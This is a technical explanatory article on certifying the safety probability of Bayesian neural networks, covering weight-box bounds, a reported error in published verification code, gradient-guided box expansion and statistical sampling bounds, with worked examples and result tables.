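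The 2020 algorithm centres its boxes on random draws, which is far worse. For one weight, the difference between its value at the centre of the box and its value in a new draw has standard deviation σ√2, so it is within ±3σ with probability 0.966. Over 1,000 independent weights, the expected probability of the box is 0.966^1000, or about 10⁻¹⁵. Covering half of the posterior would take hundreds of trillions of such boxes, even if none overlapped.

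The two groups disagree about how many boxes a verifier needs. Wicker and colleagues state that the number of draws must grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons for a given approximation error. Batten and colleagues argue that it must grow exponentially with the number of weights. The arithmetic supports Batten and colleagues when the margin is fixed. If each weight falls in its interval with probability at most p, then M boxes over n weights hold at most M·pⁿ of the posterior probability.

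A single wide box centred on the mean avoids this collapse. Because Gaussian tails are thin, the margin needs to grow only slowly with the number of weights. To hold 95% of the posterior, the box needs a margin of 1.96 standard deviations for one weight, about 4.05 for 1,000 weights and about 5.45 for a million.

With a million weights, a small change in the margin greatly changes how much of the posterior a box holds. A centred box holds 0.001 of the posterior at a margin of 4.5, 0.56 at 5 and 0.998 at 6. Certificates for large networks therefore tend to give lower bounds near 0 or near 1. Batten and colleagues tested one of their own algorithms on a network with 256 hidden neurons and found that 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a lower bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%.

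The obstacle is now certifying such a wide box, and a better checker can't always overcome it. One example is the linear network y = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₅₆x₂₅₆, where T is the single input whose coordinates all equal 1. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the output is safe if it lies between −96σ and 96σ. Positive and negative weights largely cancel in a random draw, so y has a standard deviation of only 16σ. An unsafe output is therefore a six-standard-deviation event, and P_safe is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹.

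A box, by contrast, includes the network whose weights are all at the upper ends of their intervals. With a margin of γ, that network outputs 256γσ, so a centred box is safe only if γ is at most 0.375. At γ = 0.375, the box has a posterior probability of about 0.292^256, or 10⁻¹³⁷. Varying the interval widths or moving the box can't increase this probability. A single box can therefore certify only a negligible part of this posterior, even though almost every network drawn from it is safe.

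Certification is possible in practice because the posterior is narrow in absolute terms. Batten and colleagues report that the weights of the image classifiers from the 2020 paper have standard deviations of about 0.00001. A margin of 5.45 standard deviations moves each weight by about 0.00005. Even if all 784 pixels of an image are at full brightness, this shifts the pre-activation of a first-layer neuron by no more than about 0.04.

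### The 2020 experiments

Wicker and colleagues tested the algorithm on the aircraft collision-avoidance task used earlier to compare IBP with LBP. The network receives four numbers that describe an encounter between two aircraft and scores nine possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or an instruction to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. They trained the BNN on about 5 million encounters in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". Its test accuracy was 91%.

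They then checked four properties. Two required the descend or climb advisory to rank first throughout a region, and the other two required that it never rank first in a region. They published these lower bounds on P_safe:

| Property | Boxes tested | Bound with IBP | Bound with LBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descend always ranks first | 10,500 | 0.9739 | 0.9798 |
| Climb always ranks first | 9,000 | 0.9701 | 0.9867 |
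| Descend never ranks first | 2,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Climb never ranks first | 2,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

IBP took 26 to 136 seconds per property, and LBP took 139 to 723. In the first two rows, T consists of three separate boxes of inputs. Wicker and colleagues bounded P_safe for each box and combined the results with the union bound. If the bounds are p₁, p₂ and p₃, a drawn network is safe on all three boxes with probability at least 1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) − (1 − p₃).

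The second set of experiments used MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. For 100 test images, Wicker and colleagues bounded the probability that a network drawn from the posterior would keep the BNN's original answer under every permitted change to the pixels. They allowed changes of up to 0.025 per pixel for networks with one hidden layer and 0.001 for networks with two. For networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, they used IBP and reported lower bounds above 0.9 for more than half of the images.

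To judge how tight the bounds were, they also estimated P_safe from 500 networks drawn from the posterior. For networks with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, they reported a certified bound within 5% of this estimate. This is surprisingly close, since boxes in so many dimensions should hold almost no probability.

### The error in the code

Batten and colleagues found the likely explanation when they used the published code as a baseline for their own algorithms. The paper's method is to multiply the probabilities across the weights for each box and then add up the boxes. The code did this in the opposite order. For each weight, it collected the intervals from all the kept boxes, merged those that overlapped and added up their probabilities. Then it multiplied these sums across the weights.

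The two-weight example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the kept boxes are the disjoint squares [0.90, 0.95]² and [1.05, 1.10]². Both are safe, since w₁ − w₂ never exceeds 0.05 in either. Each interval lies between one and two standard deviations from the mean and has probability 0.136, so each square has probability 0.136² ≈ 0.0185. The correct total is about 0.037.

The program would add the two intervals first, giving 0.272 for each weight, and then return 0.272² ≈ 0.074. This is twice the correct value because the set

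([0.90, 0.95] ∪ [1.05, 1.10]) × ([0.90, 0.95] ∪ [1.05, 1.10])

consists of four squares, only two of which passed the test. One of the extra squares has w₁ in [1.05, 1.10] and w₂ in [0.90, 0.95]. There w₁ − w₂ lies between 0.10 and 0.20, so every network in it is unsafe except at a single corner.

The overcount grows very quickly with dimension. Two disjoint boxes over 1,000 weights become a grid of up to 2^1000 boxes, only two of which are certified. If the intervals for each weight overlap enough to merge into one, the program returns the probability of the smallest box that encloses all the kept ones. With thousands of draws, this box spans several standard deviations in every direction and can hold most of the posterior probability, although nobody has checked the box as a whole. The program's output can therefore be close to 1 even when the certified boxes hold almost none of the posterior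 probability.

Batten and colleagues conclude that the method is correct but that the published MNIST values are large overestimates. They asked two machine-learning experts to review the relevant code without suggesting that it might contain an error, and both independently found the same error.

They then reran the corrected method on six MNIST networks from the 2020 paper, using LBP and searching for the best margin to make the baseline a fair comparison. The table gives the average certified lower bound on P_safe, with network sizes calculated from the layer widths.

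| Hidden layers | Weights and biases | Permitted change per pixel | Average certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 neurons | 102,000 | 0.025 | 26% |
| 1 × 256 neurons | 204,000 | 0.025 | 22% |
| 1 × 512 neurons | 407,000 | 0.025 | 10% |
| 2 × 256 neurons | 269,000 | 0.001 | 72% |
| 2 × 512 neurons | 670,000 | 0.001 | 22% |
| 2 × 1,024 neurons | 1,864,000 | 0.001 | 0% |

The 72% for two layers of 256 neurons is compatible with the published claim that more than half of the images had bounds above 0.9. But the last row covers the only network of the six with more than a million weights, and there the corrected runs do not support the claim of non-trivial bounds. Some of the shortfall may come from the networks themselves, since this one classifies only 68% of unaltered images correctly.

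The published bounds of 0.97 and above for collision avoidance are also in doubt, because Wicker and colleagues released the same code for all of their experiments. Batten and colleagues did not rerun the collision-avoidance ones. The BNN for this task has about 7,200 weights and biases. For 10,500 boxes to reach a total of 0.97, the average box must hold at least 0.00009 of the posterior. Boxes around random draws need a margin of at least 4.5 standard deviations to hold that much on average. With a smaller margin, the correct total would be below 0.97, but the faulty program could still have returned that figure. The comparison of IBP with LBP on this task is in doubt for the same reason.

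Similar arithmetic raises a problem for the 2023 paper. For a second collision-avoidance task, it divides the input space into 1.8 million regions and reports that P_safe is above 0.98 in 74% of them. Its stated settings are five boxes per region and a margin of 2.5 standard deviations, and its BNNs have 125 hidden neurons and more than 1,000 weights. One such box holds at most 0.9876^1000 ≈ 0.000004 of the posterior, so five hold at most 0.00002, and these settings can't produce a certified bound of 0.98. Batten and colleagues traced the error only in the 2020 code, so the cause of this discrepancy is unclear.

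Wicker and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply or correction. Their 2023 paper came out before Batten and colleagues reported the error, and Wicker, Patane and colleagues published a later version of that paper in 2024. Readers can use the box formula to check whether a number from this line of work is plausible. They can calculate the maximum probability that the boxes could hold from just the margin, the number of boxes and the number of weights.

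## Tighter lower bounds, and upper bounds from unsafe weights

The 2020 algorithm uses the same weight margin for every input, although the widest box that passes the safety check can differ greatly between inputs. Batten and colleagues propose two algorithms that adjust the box to each input.

### Growing a box until the check fails

Pure iterative expansion (PIE) draws a weight vector w′ from the posterior and tests a sequence of growing boxes around it. If σ is the vector of posterior standard deviations and λ is a step size, box number j is

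[ w′ − jλσ, w′ + jλσ ], for j = 1, 2, 3, …

PIE stops at the first box that fails and keeps the one before it. If box 1 fails, the draw contributes nothing. After a set number of draws, the algorithm calculates the posterior probability of the union of the kept boxes.

In the earlier example, the network is y = ReLU(w₁x) − ReLU(w₂x), x lies in [0, 1], outputs up to 0.1 count as safe, and the weights are independent Gaussians with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.05. If the draw equals the mean and λ is 0.25, the first four boxes pass and hold 0.039, 0.147, 0.299 and 0.466 of the posterior. The fifth contains w₁ = 1.0625 and w₂ = 0.9375, for which the network outputs 0.125 at x = 1, so PIE keeps the fourth. If outputs up to 0.2 were safe, PIE with the same settings would continue to the eighth box and return 0.911, whereas a fixed margin of one standard deviation would still give 0.466.

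The step size limits how closely PIE can approach the widest safe box. With λ = 0.75, the box at 0.75 standard deviations passes and the next box, at 1.5, fails, so the bound is only 0.299. A smaller step can get closer to the widest safe box but needs more checks.

### Stretching the box on its harmless sides

PIE extends every weight's interval equally in both directions, but often only one direction is dangerous. In the example, the output rises with w₁ and falls with w₂, so lowering w₁ or raising w₂ never makes a safe network unsafe. Every network with w₁ ≤ 1.05 and w₂ ≥ 0.95 is safe. This unbounded box holds 0.841² ≈ 0.708 of the posterior, compared with 0.466 for the symmetric one. No single safe box can hold more, because any increase in the upper limit on w₁ requires an equal increase in the lower limit on w₂, and the product of the two probabilities is largest when both limits are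 equally far from the mean.

Gradient-guided iterative expansion (GIE) uses the network's gradient to find the harmless sides. Batten and colleagues write the safe set as a single constraint, a · y ≥ b. GIE calculates the gradient of a · f^w(x) with respect to the weights, at the drawn vector w′ and the centre x of the input region. A small increase in a weight with a positive gradient entry, or a small decrease in one with a negative entry, moves the output away from the unsafe boundary.

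Let e⁺ be the vector with a 1 for every weight whose gradient is positive or zero, and a 0 for every other weight. Let e⁻ have a 1 wherever the gradient is negative or zero. With multiplication entry by entry, box number j is

[ w′ − jλσ(1 + ρe⁻), w′ + jλσ(1 + ρe⁺) ],

where ρ > 0 controls the amount of stretching. Setting ρ to 0 gives PIE.

In the example, the constraint is −y ≥ −0.1, so the gradient is negative for w₁ and positive for w₂. Starting from the mean with λ = 0.25 and ρ = 1, GIE keeps the box with w₁ in [0.90, 1.05] and w₂ in [0.95, 1.10], which contains 0.670 of the posterior probability. Raising ρ to 2 increases this to 0.706, close to the limit of 0.708.

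GIE stretches both sides of the interval when the gradient is zero. This often happens in ReLU networks, where a weight that feeds a switched-off neuron has no effect on the output until the neuron switches on. The gradient describes the network only near w′ and at one input, so stretching a side may be harmful. The certificate remains sound because LBP still checks the whole box.

### When the new bounds are at least as tight

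For the same draws and the same λ, PIE's bound is never below the bound from fixed boxes with margin λ, provided both use the exact probability of the union. For each draw, PIE first tests the fixed box. If that box passes, PIE keeps it or a larger box that contains it. If it fails, neither method adds a box. The union of PIE's boxes therefore contains the union of the fixed boxes. The shortened inclusion–exclusion sum B₁ − B₂ could still be lower for PIE, because larger boxes overlap more.

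Batten and colleagues state that a similar proof covers GIE, but GIE never tests the fixed box, because its first box is already wider. Their own two-weight network, ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x)), gives a counterexample when x = 1, the weights are standard Gaussian and outputs up to 1 count as safe. Let λ = 0.6 and ρ = 1, and suppose the draw is w₁ = −0.5 and w₂ = 3. The fixed box has w₁ in [−1.1, 0.1] and w₂ in [2.4, 3.6]. The network's outputs on this box never exceed 0.36, so the box passes.

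At this draw the inner neuron is off, so both gradients are zero and GIE stretches every side. Its first box has w₁ in [−1.7, 0.7] and w₂ in [1.8, 4.2]. This box includes a network that outputs 2.94, so GIE discards the draw. From this draw alone, fixed boxes and PIE both give a lower bound of 0.003, while GIE gives 0. GIE would regain the guarantee if it tested the fixed box before stretching, which would add one check per draw.

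So PIE can beat GIE, even though it did worse in the earlier example. Batten and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and give an excessively large ρ as one reason for it.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The proof compares the methods on the same draws, but PIE and GIE use more checks per draw. To make the experiment fair, Batten and colleagues gave each method the same limit on LBP calls per image, so the corrected fixed-box method could use its calls on additional draws.

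Besides the six MNIST networks from the 2020 paper, they trained two with wider posteriors (standard deviations of about 0.001 instead of 0.00001). A ninth network classifies CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It has five ordinary convolutional layers followed by three Bayesian layers. The table shows the average certified lower bound on P_safe for each method.

| Network | Permitted change per pixel | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
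|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| MNIST, 1 × 256 | 0.025 | 22.0% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| MNIST, 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| MNIST, 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| MNIST, 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 2 × 50, wider posterior | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| MNIST, 2 × 150, wider posterior | 0.001 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
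| CIFAR-10, convolutional | printed as 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

Most of the improvement on the networks with one hidden layer comes from letting the box grow. The bound for the 1 × 512 network more than triples. The largest gain is 32.4 percentage points, for the 1 × 128 network, although the paper's abstract claims bounds "up to 40% tighter". The bound for the 2 × 1,024 network stays at zero with every method.

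The sample of images seems small. Every accuracy in the paper's table is a multiple of 2%, as are the fixed-box bounds for the six older networks. A sample of 50 images would produce this pattern if the bound for each image were close to 0 or 1, and the paper's experiment on ρ used 50 images. If the main comparison used the same number, GIE's gain over PIE on the 2 × 512 network amounts to about two images.

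The paper does not explain the zero for CIFAR-10. Taken literally, it means that T contains only the unaltered image, so 35.6% would bound the probability of a correct answer without any attack. It could also be a misprint or a small value rounded to zero. The comparison between methods still holds if all three used the same value, but the result is not evidence of robustness to altered photographs.

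Stretching helped most on the CIFAR-10 network, which Batten and colleagues attribute to its larger share of images with intermediate bounds. Without stretching, about 31% of its correctly classified images had a bound between 0.1% and 99.9%, compared with 11% for the 1 × 256 network. For one CIFAR-10 image, changing ρ from 0 to 0.2 raised the bound from 36.5% to 97.8%. Computing the gradients added between 0.2% and 3.3% to the running time.

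PIE took eight expansion steps to reach a meaningful bound on any network, and at most 13 to reach its maximum on the MNIST networks. Such an abrupt rise is expected with so many weights.

As published, both algorithms start from random draws, which makes the check harder than necessary. For the roughly 102,000 weights and biases of the 1 × 128 network, a box centred on the mean needs a margin of about 4.5 standard deviations to hold half of the posterior, while a box centred on a typical draw needs about 6.4. Starting at the mean would give LBP a narrower box to certify.

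Batten and colleagues also estimated P_safe directly by drawing 50 networks from the posterior and checking each with IBP. For most of the Bayesian networks, a gap remained between the certified bounds and these estimates, but the paper shows its size only in a chart. The true gap may be wider, because IBP can reject a safe network and so make the estimate too low.

For larger networks, Batten and colleagues suggest replacing bound propagation with a tighter verifier. PIE and GIE can use any verifier that handles weight boxes.

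### Proving that a box is unsafe

A low lower bound can mean either that the BNN is often unsafe or that the method failed to certify safe weights. An upper bound on P_safe helps to distinguish these cases. Wicker and colleagues introduced one in 2023, based on the maximal unsafe weight set

K = { w : f^w(x) ∉ S for some x ∈ T }.

Every weight vector belongs either to K or to the maximal safe set H, so P_safe is 1 minus the posterior probability of K. An unsafe weight set K̂ is any subset of K. Since it can't hold more probability than K,

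P_safe(T, S) ≤ 1 − ∫_K̂ q(w) dw.

A box that fails the safety check doesn't automatically qualify as an unsafe weight set. The verifier has to prove that every network in the box gives an unsafe output somewhere in T. The input that causes the failure may differ from one network to the next, but it is enough to find one input x* that causes all of them to fail. Wicker and colleagues look for x* with an adversarial attack:

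1. Draw a weight vector w′ and build a box around it.
2. Attack the single network f^w′ to find an input x* in T with an unsafe output.
3. Run IBP or LBP on the whole box with the input fixed at x*.
4. Keep the box if its output range lies entirely outside S.

They suggest two standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method changes every input coordinate by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and returns to T whenever a step leaves it. The attack only finds a candidate, and step 3 supplies the proof, so a weak attack may miss unsafe boxes but can't produce a false upper bound.

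Step 4 requires the whole output range to lie outside S, not just part of it. When S has several constraints, it is enough to show that one of them fails throughout the box. For a classifier, this means finding a wrong class that outscores the correct one at x* for every network in the box. The verifier can merge this constraint with the last layer, as it does in a safety check.

In the running example, an attack on the network with w₁ = 1.10 and w₂ = 0.90 moves x to 1, where the output is 0.20. At x = 1, every network with w₁ above 1.05 and w₂ below 0.95 has an output above 0.1. These weights have posterior probability 0.159² ≈ 0.025, so P_safe is at most 0.975. Fixing x removes the dependence between the two terms, so IBP can prove that these weights are unsafe, although it failed to certify the safe box.

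The method misses some boxes that contain only unsafe networks. Suppose the output of each network in a box has a narrow, unsafe peak, and one weight determines where in T the peak lies. Every network is unsafe, but no single input makes them all fail. Dividing the box into narrower ones solves the problem if each narrower box has a single input that lies under all its networks' peaks.

As in the lower bound, overlapping boxes are a problem, because counting the overlaps twice would make the upper bound too low. A verifier can avoid this by using disjoint boxes or by subtracting B₁ − B₂ from 1.

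### Safe, unsafe or undecided

Let P^L and P^U be the lower and upper bounds on P_safe. A BNN is safe with probability at least η if P^L ≥ η, and it is not if P^U < η. Otherwise, the result is undecided. In the example, P^L = 0.708 and P^U = 0.975, so the BNN meets a requirement of η = 0.7 and fails one of η = 0.98. The bounds leave η = 0.9 undecided, although the true value of P_safe, 0.921, meets that requirement.

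A user can also set separate thresholds for safety and unsafety. Wicker and colleagues required P^L > 0.98 for "safe" and P^U < 0.05 for "unsafe" in their horizontal collision-avoidance study. An undecided result can mean that P_safe lies between the thresholds or that the bounds are too loose.

That study's stated settings can produce neither a "safe" nor an "unsafe" verdict. Its five boxes per region hold at most 0.00002 of the posterior, so P^U can't fall below 0.99998. Yet the paper reports upper bounds below 0.05 for about a fifth of the regions.

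The two bounds also give a range for how much input change a BNN tolerates. Wicker and colleagues define the maximum robust radius as the largest change for which P^L exceeds a threshold, and the minimum unrobust radius as the smallest change for which P^U falls below a second threshold. They raise the permitted change from 0 in steps of 0.01 until the safety proof fails, then lower it from 0.5 until the unsafety proof fails. With both thresholds at 0.7, they report radii of about 0.03 and 0.06 for a BNN that predicts the strength of concrete from eight measurements.

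These numbers are doubtful too. The BNN has 100 hidden neurons and about 1,000 weights, and the experiment used ten boxes with a margin of two standard deviations. Such boxes hold less than 10⁻¹⁹ of the posterior, far too little to establish either radius. In the later version of the paper, from 2024, Wicker and colleagues keep the definitions and the two-sided bound but report no upper bounds on P_safe from their experiments. They do report that a single box with a suitable margin can give a lower bound of 0.8 for a BNN trained to be robust, which supports the case for a few large boxes. They also describe the method of Batten and colleagues as based on mixed-integer linear programming, but PIE and GIE use LBP.

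Even with wide margins, tight bounds are hard to get when P_safe is near 0.5. A safe box and an unsafe box can't overlap, so their intervals for at least one weight must be disjoint. In a large network, a box must also span several standard deviations in nearly every weight to hold much probability. A large safe box and a large unsafe box can therefore both exist only if one or a few weights largely decide whether the network is safe. Otherwise the verifier needs an enormous number of smaller boxes.

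### Closing the gap by splitting

In two dimensions, a few more boxes narrow the range considerably. In the running example, two more safe boxes raise the lower bound from 0.708 to 0.844, with overlaps counted once. One has w₁ ≤ 1.10 and w₂ ≥ 1.00, and the other has w₁ ≤ 1.00 and w₂ ≥ 0.90. Two more unsafe boxes lower the upper bound from 0.975 to 0.959. One has w₁ > 1.10 and w₂ < 1.00, and the other has w₁ > 1.00 and w₂ < 0.90. More boxes would follow the boundary w₁ − w₂ = 0.1 more closely.

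*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* automates this refinement for a fixed network with random inputs. Its algorithm adds up the probabilities of safe and unsafe input boxes and splits the undecided ones until the upper and lower bounds differ by less than a chosen ε. The paper proves that the algorithm terminates with an interval containing the true probability.

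Splitting the weight boxes of a BNN already takes a lot of computation because there are so many weights, and it does not remove the error from the input region T. Even with a box of zero width, the verifier must still check an ordinary network over all of T, so it would have to split T as well.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) instead looks for one large region, as PIE and GIE do. To keep a model within its specification during retraining, it tries to find the largest connected set of parameters that it can certify, then projects each model update onto that set. A BNN verifier would need a different objective, because the largest certified region doesn't necessarily hold the most posterior probability.

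## Statistical bounds from networks sampled one at a time

In the linear network with 256 weights, a single box could certify only a negligible part of the posterior, although almost every network was safe. Sampling avoids this problem because it needs no boxes. The user draws n weight vectors independently from q(w), tests each network on all of T, and counts the safe ones. Each draw is safe with probability P_safe by definition, so the share of safe networks, p̂, estimates P_safe.

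### How many networks to draw

For any error θ, the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives

Prob[ |p̂ − P_safe| ≥ θ ] ≤ 2 exp(−2nθ²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen failure probability δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2θ²).

For an error of 0.01 and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, the logarithm is about 14.51, and dividing by 0.0002 gives about 72,500 networks. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, because each network contributes a single yes or no, whatever its size. Lowering δ from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ less than doubles the number of networks needed, but halving the error θ quadruples it.

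Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, which is a P_safe near 1/2. When nearly all networks are safe, a direct calculation does much better. If P_safe were equal to p, all n networks would pass with probability pⁿ. When all of them do pass, the user can rule out every p for which pⁿ is below δ, so with confidence 1 − δ,

P_safe ≥ δ^(1/n).

If all of 1,000 sampled networks are safe, P_safe is at least 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.993 with confidence 0.999. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality gives only 0.941 from the same data. If all of 1,375 sampled networks are safe, P_safe is at least 0.99 with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶.

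The Clopper–Pearson interval extends this calculation to samples that include failures. Its lower end is the value of p at which the probability of drawing at least as many safe networks as were observed is δ. With 990 safe networks out of 1,000 and δ = 0.001, the lower bound is 0.976, compared with 0.931 from Hoeffding. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, recommend this interval for probabilities estimated by simulation. They warn against the textbook interval based on the normal distribution, which is wrong more often than its stated confidence allows. When every sampled network is safe, the textbook interval has zero width and implies that P_safe is exactly 1.

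These guarantees require independent draws, which a single HMC chain doesn't provide. They also require the user to fix T, S and the sample size before looking at any results.

### What a test proves about one network

The formulas assume that the user knows which of the sampled networks are safe. How much the user really knows depends on the test.

An adversarial attack tries only some of the points in T, so it can prove that a network is unsafe but can't prove that it is safe. The share of networks that an attack breaks can therefore be used to bound P_safe from above, but not from below.

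With an incomplete verifier, such as IBP or LBP, the share of sampled networks that pass can be used to compute a lower bound on the probability of safety, but this bound may be far below the true probability.

A complete verifier keeps dividing the problem until it finds a proof or a counterexample. In practice, users set a time limit, which may leave some cases undecided. They must count these cases as unsafe when computing the lower bound on the probability of safety, and as safe when computing the upper bound.

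Suppose a complete verifier proves 900 of 1,000 sampled networks safe, finds counterexamples for 60 and runs out of time on 40. The safe share of the sample is between 0.90 and 0.94. Clopper–Pearson bounds with confidence 0.999 on each side then place P_safe between 0.867 and 0.961. Drawing more networks would reduce the statistical part of this gap, but not the part due to timeouts.

### What verifiers of fixed networks can handle

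Sampling requires verifying only networks with fixed weights, a problem that has received far more work than verification over weight boxes. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures progress on it. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines LBP with systematic splitting, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that runs an attack and then LBP without splitting, solved 1,551.

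One benchmark of small collision-avoidance networks, with 300 neurons each, shows how this difference could affect an estimate of P_safe. Three tools solved all 186 problems, proving safety in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47. SuperSimple proved safety in 54 and found counterexamples in 38. If the 186 problems had been networks sampled from a posterior, 75% of them would have been safe, but SuperSimple would have bounded that share only between 29% and 80%.

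Image classifiers are harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 robustness checks on six convolutional networks trained to be certifiable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 5% of the checks (2,994), and 14% of those on one network. If verification timed out on 14% of the networks sampled from a posterior, the lower bound on P_safe could not exceed 0.86, even if every network were safe.

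Running time also limits the sample size. At ten seconds per network, 1,375 checks take under four hours on one machine, and 72,500 take more than eight days. The checks are independent, so they can run in parallel on several machines.

Verifiers also return incorrect results. The organisers counted one for α,β-CROWN in the main track, 94 for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum, including claims of a violation without a valid counterexample. Even an error rate of one in several thousand is far above 10⁻⁶, and the formulas for n do not account for such errors. Software that certifies weight boxes can have errors too.

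### The 2019 method and its stopping rule

Cardelli and colleagues estimate the probability p that a sampled network is unsafe, and they aim to run the verifier as few times as possible. They define "unsafe" in two ways. Under the first definition, a network is unsafe if some input in T moves the softmax probabilities by more than a set amount from their values at a reference input. The second definition concerns the predicted class, which they draw at random from the softmax probabilities. A network that spreads its probability over several classes can therefore count as unsafe because of the random draw alone, so p under this definition is not 1 − P_safe.

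Their algorithm starts with the Hoeffding sample size, which they call the Chernoff bound. After each network, it computes a confidence interval [a, b] for p, with failure probability α < δ. It then applies a bound based on work by Massart, which needs fewer samples when p is close to 0 or 1. When b < 1/2, Cardelli and colleagues give this as

n > 2/(9θ²) · ln( 2/(δ − α) ) · (3b + θ)(3(1 − b) − θ).

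The algorithm stops when the number of networks tested reaches the smaller of the two sample sizes. In the experiments, θ and δ were both 0.075 and α was 0.05, so Hoeffding's inequality requires 292 networks. With a Clopper–Pearson interval, the algorithm stops after about 94 networks if none of them fails.

The repeated checking weakens the guarantee. A 95% interval can miss p with probability up to 5% at each sample size, so the probability that it misses at one or more of many sample sizes can be higher. Cardelli and colleagues do not correct for this. Budde and colleagues explain that stopping as soon as an interval is narrow enough is not sound in general, because the estimate and the width of the interval are correlated. They accept a two-step version, in which the user allots part of δ to a rough interval from a first sample and uses that interval to calculate a fixed final sample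 size. Testing all 292 networks would also restore the guarantee.

### The 2019 experiments

Only one set of experiments used a verifier. In those experiments, Cardelli and colleagues trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to tell handwritten ones from sevens, and examined two images. Because the verifier could not handle changes to a whole image, they allowed changes to only one small part of each image.

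The experiments compared posteriors from HMC, VI and Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off neurons. As the permitted change grew, the estimated robustness fell gradually for HMC and VI but abruptly from 1 to 0 for dropout, so nearly all the sampled dropout networks failed at about the same point. The three BNNs had similar accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

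The larger experiments instead used attacks, on 50 images from the full set of handwritten digits, at an average of 120 seconds per image, and on a traffic-sign classifier with about 4.3 million weights. The results show how often particular attacks succeed against networks drawn from the posterior, but give no lower bound on the probability of safety. Under strong attacks on the traffic-sign classifier, measured robustness stayed above zero for HMC and dropout because the class was drawn at random, so it could be correct by chance even when the attack had fooled the network.

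The chosen confidence is also modest for 50 images, because a failure probability of 0.075 per image allows an average of nearly four estimates to be off by more than 0.075.

### Simulated driving

*Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* uses the Hoeffding sample size to estimate two other probabilities. The first is the probability that a car stays within safe limits for a whole drive, when the BNN always takes its most probable steering action and the randomness comes from the simulated world. The second is the posterior probability that a sampled network steers close to the BNN's decision for the current camera image. Neither is P_safe, because the first involves no weight sampling and the second concerns one image instead of a region.

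On a roundabout in varied weather, the estimated probability of a safe drive was 0.77 for HMC, 0.91 for VI and 0.58 for dropout, each with an error of ±0.05. The study does not state the confidence level, but at 95% confidence this error would require 738 simulated drives. Dropout had a perfect score in the weather it was trained in and failed badly in rain. A statistical guarantee covers only the conditions that the simulator samples, so tests in clear weather alone would have missed the problem.

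The second probability served as a warning signal. In one test, the car approached a stationary vehicle in unfamiliar conditions. The system slowed the car when fewer than 70% of the sampled networks agreed with the decision, and braked when fewer than 60% did. It also slowed the car when another measure of uncertainty was high. The estimated probability of avoiding a collision rose from 0.00 to 0.90.

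### Certified or statistical

A certified bound can be wrong only because of software or rounding errors, and anyone can repeat the proof. A statistical bound depends on how its author drew the sample. The author could repeat the experiment until the result looked good, and readers could not detect this from the published number.

Certified boxes can also be useful after the bound has been calculated. A system that draws new weights for every query can check whether they lie in a certified box, and redraw if they don't. If the posterior changes but T and S stay the same, the proof for each box remains valid and only the box's probability needs recalculating, whereas an estimate from samples would normally need new draws.

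Boxes have a further advantage when the target probability is extremely close to 1. For 1,000 independent Gaussian weights, a centred box with a margin of seven standard deviations contains all but about 3 × 10⁻⁹ of the posterior probability. If LBP can certify that box, one check establishes a bound for which sampling would need about 2.7 billion networks, all of them safe, at confidence 0.999.

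The case for sampling is that LBP often can't certify such a box, and smaller boxes contain less and less of the probability as the number of weights grows. The certified bound may be 0.2 or 0 for a BNN that is nearly always safe. In the linear example, 1,000 sampled networks would almost certainly all pass and give a bound of 0.993, whereas the best single box gives almost zero. A failure probability of 10⁻⁶ may matter little compared with that difference, or with the error in the approximate posterior, which affects both kinds of bound.

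Making many claims at once requires only a moderately larger sample. To keep the total failure probability at 10⁻⁶ over 10,000 input regions, the user sets δ to 10⁻¹⁰ for each region. The Hoeffding sample then grows from about 72,500 networks to about 119,000. The verifier can use the same networks for every region, but it must check each network on each region.

Sampling also produces a list of individual networks that the verifier has proved safe. A manufacturer that installs a single network can choose one from this list instead of sampling a new one, so it has a safety proof for the network it uses, whatever the value of P_safe.

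The user can combine the two methods. If certified boxes hold 0.7 of the posterior probability, the user only needs to sample from the remaining 0.3, by discarding draws that land in a box. Any error in the estimate for that part is multiplied by 0.3 in the total, so a total error of 0.01 at confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ requires about 6,500 verified networks instead of 72,500.

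## Bounds on the averaged prediction

P_safe concerns single networks drawn from the posterior, but most deployed BNNs average the outputs of many networks and act on the average.

In Bayesian decision theory, the final answer ŷ is the one with the lowest expected loss. If every wrong class has the same loss, this is the class with the highest mean probability. For squared error it is the mean output, and for absolute error the median. Unequal losses change the threshold for predicting a class. For example, if the loss from missing a disease is nine times the loss from a false alarm, the best rule is to predict the disease whenever its mean probability exceeds 0.1.

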